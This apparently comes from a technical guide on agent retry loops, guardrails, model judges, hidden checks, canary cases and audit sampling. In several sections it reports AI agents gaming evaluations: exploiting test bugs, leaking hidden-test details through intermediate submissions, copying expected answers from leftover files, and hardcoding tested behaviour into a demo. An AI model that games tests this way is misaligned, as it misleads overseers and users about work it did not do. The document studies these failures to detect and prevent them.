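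The choice made a far larger difference when METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same kind of agent.

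| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been informative, which helps explain the very wide interval. Counting them as successes gave a value far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

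Counting exploits as failures is sensible for estimating how much finished work the model would deliver, because an exploit doesn't do the task. But this can underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks if it hadn't cheated. METR therefore also relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend when it judged that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. All three estimates also depend on which cheating attempts METR detected, and METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

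In one of the exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol put code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. A failed attempt can therefore help the agent pass later without doing the work, and an evaluator who examines only final submissions may miss this.

Wahi measured a similar distortion in tests of agents that analyze contracts. The agents found the expected answers in files left over from earlier evaluations and copied them. They passed all 47 cases, while the same agent setup passed 68.1 percent without access to files or other tools. The copied answers matched the reference exactly, so a more accurate comparison would not have exposed them.

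### When a failure improves the score

A metric can improve because part of the evaluation has stopped working. Wahi describes an example from an early prototype of a system for improving a model judge, which rated codebases from 1 to 5. A second language model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, and the system kept the version with the lowest mean absolute error (the average distance between the judge's ratings and the reference ratings).

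In one rewrite, the optimizer replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge had nothing left to grade by and returned ordinary prose without the required rating fields. The program that read its replies found no ratings, so it entered a 3 for every quality without reporting an error.

The human ratings happened to be closer to 3 than to the judge's earlier mix of 4s and 5s, so the mean absolute error improved from 0.96 to 0.92. The system then chose the broken instructions as the best version. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the mistake, although a table in the same paper lists the incident among the automated rejections.

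Suppose four codebases deserve ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge gives them 4, 4, 5 and 5. The judge is off by 1.5 points on average. Giving every codebase a 3 would be off by only 0.5 points on average, even though it wouldn't distinguish the best codebase from the worst.

The incident happened in a system that searched for better instructions, but a similar default would do as much harm in a retry loop. Suppose a guardrail accepts reports that score 3 or more and records a 3 whenever it can't read the judge's reply. If none of the replies are readable, final acceptance will rise to 100 percent and attempts per task will fall to one, both of which look like improvements. The catch-all handlers in CrewAI's examples reject the output when an error occurs, so a broken guardrail makes the agent look bad.

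In Wahi's systems, correct work could also get a pass rate of zero. After one change of instructions, an agent returned its findings as a list instead of the JSON object the scoring script expected, and the script crashed on every such reply.

Wang and colleagues found a related problem in Who&When, a public collection of failed runs by groups of agents. In 26 of 58 runs from one system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In the collection, 21 of these 25 failures are labeled as the fault of an agent other than the one the filter stopped. Wang and colleagues counted these crashes with a text search, so the count doesn't depend on a model's reading of the runs.

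It is safest to record unreadable verdicts and crashed runs as a separate category and still count those tasks in the total. If they were dropped, crashes on hard tasks could raise the success rate. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) keeps failed and incomplete runs in the denominator.

### What a fair report states

A report on a retried system should begin with the maximum number of attempts and what information the agent received between them. It should also name the guardrail and say whether the same check produced the final score. If it did, the report should call the result an acceptance rate.

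The results should cover every task the agent started. Wang and colleagues recommend separating completed tasks from policy violations, escalations and timeouts, and checking some of a model judge's verdicts for false accepts and false rejects. For a guardrail loop, the report should also count guardrail failures and tasks that ran out of retries. It should give the first-attempt acceptance rate next to the final rate, along with attempts per task and the full cost. If the agent exploited any tests, the report should state how many cases the evaluators found and how they counted them.

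The wrong-delivery rate requires independent labels, usually for a sample of the accepted outputs. The team can then calculate

```
wrong-delivery rate = final acceptance rate × share of accepted outputs that are wrong
```

The labeled outputs should be ones the team didn't use to adjust the guardrail. Wahi's judge matched the reference score exactly on 80 percent of the 15 codebases used to tune it, but on only 52 percent of the full set of 54. Uncertainty estimates should treat the task as the unit, because several attempts at one report are not independent.

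The company that switched models could summarize its results fairly in a few sentences: "The agent worked on 1,000 report tasks, with up to four attempts at each and no feedback between attempts. The guardrail accepted 56 percent of first drafts and eventually accepted a report for 96 percent of tasks, leaving 4 percent with no report. The average task took 1.72 attempts and cost $0.93. Based on an independent review of a sample, we estimate that 65 percent of tasks ended in a correct report and 31 percent in a wrong one."

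## When to stop, escalate and audit

When a guardrail rejects an output, code may be able to repair the fault, or a person may have to take over, so the loop doesn't always have to run the agent again. Critique and Repair, Handschuh and colleagues' design for choosing between these responses, sorts failures into six kinds. The table applies them to the manager's report.

| Failure | Response | Example |
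|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | Ask again and state the problem, up to a limit | The report isn't valid JSON |
| Unsupported statement | Reject the statement and give the reason | A quotation isn't in its source |
| Forbidden action | Refuse, and give the model the reason on its next turn | The agent tries to email a draft |
| Missing part | Work out what is missing and treat the answer as unknown | There is no section on costs |
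| Failed call | Stop and report the reason | The model never replied |
| Plausible but wrong | None from the reply alone; use a source, a second reader or a person | The price is out of date |

The first five kinds determine what the loop does next. The last passes straight through it, so the developer needs other measures after acceptance.

### Repair, retry, then stop

Code should repair whatever it can without guessing. Handschuh and colleagues let a program correct a reply only if already trusted facts entail the correction. They don't let it turn the German answer "ja" into "yes", for example, because that is an interpretation. Stripping a code fence from valid JSON follows the rule because the content stays the same, but replacing a dead link with a page that has a similar title breaks it.

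A retry is appropriate when an error message can help the model fix the fault. In a small test by Handschuh and colleagues, models repaired 5 of their 10 faulty rules at the first request, and all 10 when the message stated the fix.

The loop should stop before the cap if it makes no progress. In Critique and Repair, it stops when the same error message comes back twice in a row. A model judge may word the same complaint differently each time, so it is better to compare which requirement failed instead. If the manager's agent still has only four sources after being asked for a fifth, asking again probably won't help.

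A repeated error doesn't prove that the task is impossible. Adnan and Kuhn's models sometimes succeeded by starting over after five failed repairs. If the cap allows another attempt, the agent could start over once without the rejected draft.

### Rejections that a judge cannot overrule

When a loop combines mechanical checks with a model judge, the developer has to decide which takes precedence. In Wahi's PROCTOR, the mechanical checks always do. Four of them run before the judge evaluates a proposed change to an agent's prompt. They limit the number of new examples and edited instructions, check for instructions to use tools, and confirm that the prompt still parses and requires the same output format. If the judge rejects a change, the revised version must pass the same checks.

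This order also uses the fewest tokens (the word fragments that models process). In one PROCTOR run with 100 test cases, diagnosing the failures, drafting a change and judging it took about 15,000 tokens, while running the test cases took about 45 million.

Mechanical checks can be wrong, and the judge can't overrule them. PROCTOR's shared instructions allowed three new examples per change, but the check rejected any change with more than one. The model proposing changes could follow its instructions exactly and still fail. Both limits should come from a single setting. A person should also be able to override the check. Otherwise, a good 940-word report that fails it will never reach the manager.

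Handschuh and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in which code and a model can each make the decision more cautious but never less, and a missing verdict counts as a reason to hold the case. They cite a hackathon project that tested this on 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which the agent should not pay. The model alone paid 178 of the 300 and the code checks alone let through 89, but the combination paid none. It held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. On a separate set, tested before the developers added some of the checks, the combination paid 29 of 600 bad invoices. Handschuh and colleagues took these figures from the project's files and didn't rerun the test.

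### Escalation and explicit failure

A stronger model is worth trying if the first one lacks the ability to do the task. But a stronger model can't find a fifth credible source if only three exist, or decide whether the manager would accept three, so those cases need a person. After switching models, the developer has to measure the guardrail's error rates again.

The agent's own confidence shouldn't decide whether a case reaches a person. In the design by Handschuh and colleagues, rules decide the cases they cover and send the rest to a person. A model may assess an undecided case, but the person receives its assessment only as a note. For the manager's report, the person should also get the rejected drafts and messages, which may show that the guardrail was wrong. The agent should also be able to ask for help before it reaches the retry cap. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, this option sharply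 reduced GPT-5's cheating.

If nobody can take over, the loop should return an explicit failure, such as "No report passed. The last draft has three approved sources, and further searches found no others." This message is more useful than an empty result. The loop can attach the draft as long as it labels the draft as rejected.

### Setting the cap from a pilot

To choose a cap on attempts, a developer can run the full loop on past tasks, with its real rejection messages and a higher cap than she expects to need. An expert then labels every accepted output as correct or wrong. A single run with a cap of four shows what caps of one, two and three would have delivered, because the loop runs the same way under any cap until it reaches that cap. This holds only if the agent doesn't know how many attempts remain.

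For 200 reports of mixed difficulty, with the error rates from the earlier example, the pilot might look like this:

| Attempt | Tasks that reach it | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 114 | 24 |
| 2 | 62 | 20 | 12 |
| 3 | 30 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose a wrong report does 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. By the break-even rule, ignoring running costs, another attempt is worthwhile if fewer than 40 percent of the outputs accepted on that attempt are wrong. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is 38 percent on the second attempt and 50 percent on the third, so the best cap appears to be two attempts.

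The evidence is weak because with only 32 accepted outputs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the second attempt runs from about 21 to 56 percent. The developer can learn almost nothing from the seven outputs from the fourth attempt. She could label more second attempts, or choose a cap of one until she has.

### The SPLIT planner

Srinivasan Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proposes SPLIT, a method that uses a labelled pilot to plan a whole budget. SPLIT chooses which models generate answers, how many they generate, and how much of the budget goes to checking them.

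The pilot typically has 8 to 64 outputs per task. From these, SPLIT estimates how difficulty varies between tasks, whether different models fail on the same tasks, and how often the check accepts correct outputs and how often it accepts wrong ones. If a judge can assess an answer several times, SPLIT also estimates how often the judge repeats its mistakes. SPLIT then predicts the success rate of every plan that fits the budget and picks the plan with the highest rate.

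Iyengar calibrated SPLIT on half of the tasks in each dataset and tested its plans on the other half. The plans came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best allocation in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Always using the strongest model, for example, lost about 12 points on a set of mathematics problems because small budgets didn't cover even one of its answers.

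For this, SPLIT only needs to rank the plans correctly, even if its forecasts are inaccurate. On the mathematics problems, its largest forecasting error averaged 11.1 points, but most of the error was the same for every plan, and the chosen plan was only 0.54 points short of the best. The details of the model still matter. For coding agents, a version that assumed the check was equally accurate on every task fell 2.4 points short of the best plan, compared with 0.3 points when accuracy could vary.

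The coding agents also show why the number of attempts and the strictness of the check should be set together. With one attempt, SPLIT used no check, because there was no other repair to replace a rejected one. It used a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more.

SPLIT's formula assumes that attempts at a task are independent. A rejection message makes each attempt depend on the last, so the results don't carry over to loops with feedback. SPLIT also counts a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad, so it would never stop early to avoid a false accept. The manager's developer would have to subtract the harm from wrong reports before comparing plans.

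The other obstacle is the time it can take to label outputs. One of the tests used 32 outputs for each of about 70 programming tasks, which required about 2,240 labels. A computer produced these by running the programs. If an expert needed 20 minutes per report, the same number of labels would take almost 750 hours.

### A second check that the agent never sees

After the guardrail accepts an output, the developer can run a second check whose result never reaches the agent and never triggers a retry. For the manager's report, a model with the cited pages in its prompt could check whether each page supports the sentence that cites it. If the report fails this check, a person reviews it.

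Suppose this hidden check catches 80 percent of the wrong reports the guardrail accepted and wrongly flags 5 percent of the correct ones. In the case with 1,000 equally difficult tasks, four attempts deliver 818 correct reports and 172 wrong ones. The check flags 41 of the correct reports and about 138 of the wrong ones, leaving 777 correct and 34 wrong.

If the developer also retried the flagged reports, with blind retries and the same cap of four, the two checks together would deliver about 923 correct reports and 41 wrong ones. But every delivered report would have passed the hidden check, so the failure rate on that check would always be zero. Without these retries, the hidden check flagged 18 percent of accepted reports, and a rise in that figure could have warned the developer that quality was falling.

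The calculation also assumes that the hidden check is equally good at catching every wrong report. If it always misses one kind of mistake, retries favor reports with that mistake. If the loop sends the agent the hidden check's reasons for rejecting a report, the agent can tailor its next report to pass that check, as it did with the first one. A developer who wants these retries should make the hidden check part of the guardrail and build a new hidden check to measure the result.

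*Building to the Test* (2026) reports that coding agents that had the final tests while they worked passed them by putting the tested behavior directly into a throwaway demo. The library the user had requested was unused or missing. Without the tests, the agents built too little of the library. Hiding a check therefore keeps it usable as evidence, but doesn't make the agent do the task.

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) propose a compromise in which the coding agent receives an input that makes its program fail, the result, and the requirement it violates, but never the test itself or a fix. The loop has a limit, and any remaining violations go into a report for the person who decides whether to release the program. In their experiment, a model with a fresh context found more of 46 planted faults than the coding agent's own tests did. Using another company's model as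 the checker added nothing, so separating the checker from the agent's conversation may matter more than changing providers.

Each failing input still reveals part of the check. PROCTOR reveals less because it records only the overall pass rate on its hidden cases and never reads the individual failures. Even a score can mislead if a system consults it repeatedly and keeps whatever scores best. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment in which research agents' medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if their final submissions had been chosen by test score instead of the validation score that guided their search. Some of that difference is luck, because choosing the highest test score favors submissions that happened to do well on the test. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) agrees that repeated use of one validation set can create a large gap in principle,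 but starts from the observation that the gap usually stays small in machine-learning research.

### How large the gap can be

Several 2026 benchmarks measure how much worse agents do on hidden checks than on visible ones. In *OWE-Bench*, models scored an average of 18 points lower on hidden cases, and they overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points. When an agent used its own development scores to choose among eight attempts, it still gained about half as much as it would have from a perfect choice.

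The gap was wider in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which used 30 large programming tasks. The visible tests covered each feature separately, while the hidden ones combined features that the description already required. Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests but scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. More rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap and in some settings widened it.

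In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built other agents from written requirements. The builders saw only two example cases per task, and the hidden cases deliberately covered requirements that the examples left out. Among the systems built from scratch, those that ended development with a score of 90 or more out of 100 averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

An agent's own tests can be just as weak a signal. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to a program in stages. Only 52.7 percent of the stages that ended with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests, and the figure was 24.5 percent for stages that followed a failed one.

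These gaps can arise without cheating. Zhao and colleagues call theirs a "reward hacking gap", but an agent that tried honestly and couldn't make the features work together would produce the same gap. Hidden cases can also be harder than visible ones. Whatever the cause, a retry loop stops once the visible check passes, even if hidden cases still fail.

*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that between 5.6 and 18.8 percent of the programs that passed every visible check failed hidden ones, depending on the method. In one group, all 55 programs passed the visible checks on the first attempt, but five failed the hidden checks. A higher retry cap could not have helped those five, because the loop never retried.

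### Canary cases

A canary case is a test that no honest agent can pass, so a pass means something is wrong. Wahi discovered the idea through a mistake in one of 47 contract tests. The test expected the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no sensible reading of the contract would support, yet some runs passed all 47.

In these runs, the agent had copied the expected answers from leftover files. Without those files and its tools, it passed 68.1 percent. The reported scores on five other test sets were also 100 percent, but their clean scores ranged from 35.3 to 88.9 percent.

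Some of the drop may have come from the agent losing its tools. In one clean baseline, four cases timed out at first because the agent kept trying to open files it could no longer reach. But the copied answers show that the perfect scores were false.

The manager's developer could occasionally plant a request on a subject with only three credible sources. The agent should ask for help or explicitly report failure. If the guardrail accepts a report with five sources, someone should read it. If an agent gets past an impossible check in 34 percent of tasks, as in the earlier example with a cap of four, seven planted requests have about a 95 percent chance of exposing the problem at least once.

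Canaries must look like ordinary tasks but not count toward ordinary success rates. They must also be truly impossible, which is harder to guarantee than it seems, as GPT-5.2's behavior in OpenAI's audit showed. An agent could also deliberately fail a canary and cheat elsewhere, though Wahi hasn't seen this happen.

### How many outputs to audit

To learn how many accepted outputs are wrong, someone has to examine a random sample. If *p* is the expected error rate and *e* the acceptable margin, a 95 percent confidence interval requires roughly

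```
n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²
  = 1.96² × 0.17 × 0.83 / 0.05²
  ≈ 217
```

Labelling about 220 reports is enough to estimate an error rate of 17 percent to within 5 points. Comparing error rates between audits requires more reports, because two audits of this size can differ by 7 points by chance alone.

If a reviewer audits 60 reports and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 5 percent, but it may not be zero. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* reports is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is probably below 1 percent, the reviewer needs 300 reports without an error.

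Auditors should sample accepted reports separately for each attempt number. With tasks of mixed difficulty, a simple random sample of 220 accepted reports would include about 158 from first attempts and only 24 from third and fourth attempts. The estimated error rate for those late attempts would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, and that rate is needed to judge whether the retry cap is too high. Labelling 100 first attempts, 60 second attempts and 60 later ones would reduce the uncertainty to about 13 points.

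The developer then has to weight each group by its share of all accepted reports, or the retries would count too heavily. In this example, the weights are 72, 17 and 11 percent, and the overall error rate is 24 percent. The margin for the overall rate grows only from 5.7 to 5.9 points.

The reviewer shouldn't know which attempt produced a report. If the guardrail saved copies of rejected outputs, reviewing a smaller sample of them is also worthwhile because it can reveal false rejects.

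### What the measures cost

The table uses the invented examples above and assumes that an expert needs 20 minutes to label a report.

| Measure | Cost |
|---|---|
| Mechanical checks and repairs | Some programming, almost no computing |
| Another attempt | A full agent run, more delay and possibly more false accepts |
| Escalation to a person | Her time, and a wait until she is free |
| Pilot with 200 tasks | 191 labels, or about 64 hours |
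| Hidden check | One more check per accepted report, and 41 false alarms per 1,000 tasks |
| Canary cases | Seven tasks to write, and up to 28 agent runs each time |
| Audit | 220 labels, or about 73 hours |

A company that needs ten reports a year can't justify most of this. It would be better off making one attempt per report, failing explicitly if the guardrail rejects it, and having a person read every accepted report.

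A single attempt can also be better at a larger scale if wrong reports do a lot of harm, as the break-even rule showed for tasks of mixed difficulty. It also makes sense when a retry would repeat a payment or when no honest output can meet the requirement. In each case, someone has to learn of the failure early enough to act on it.
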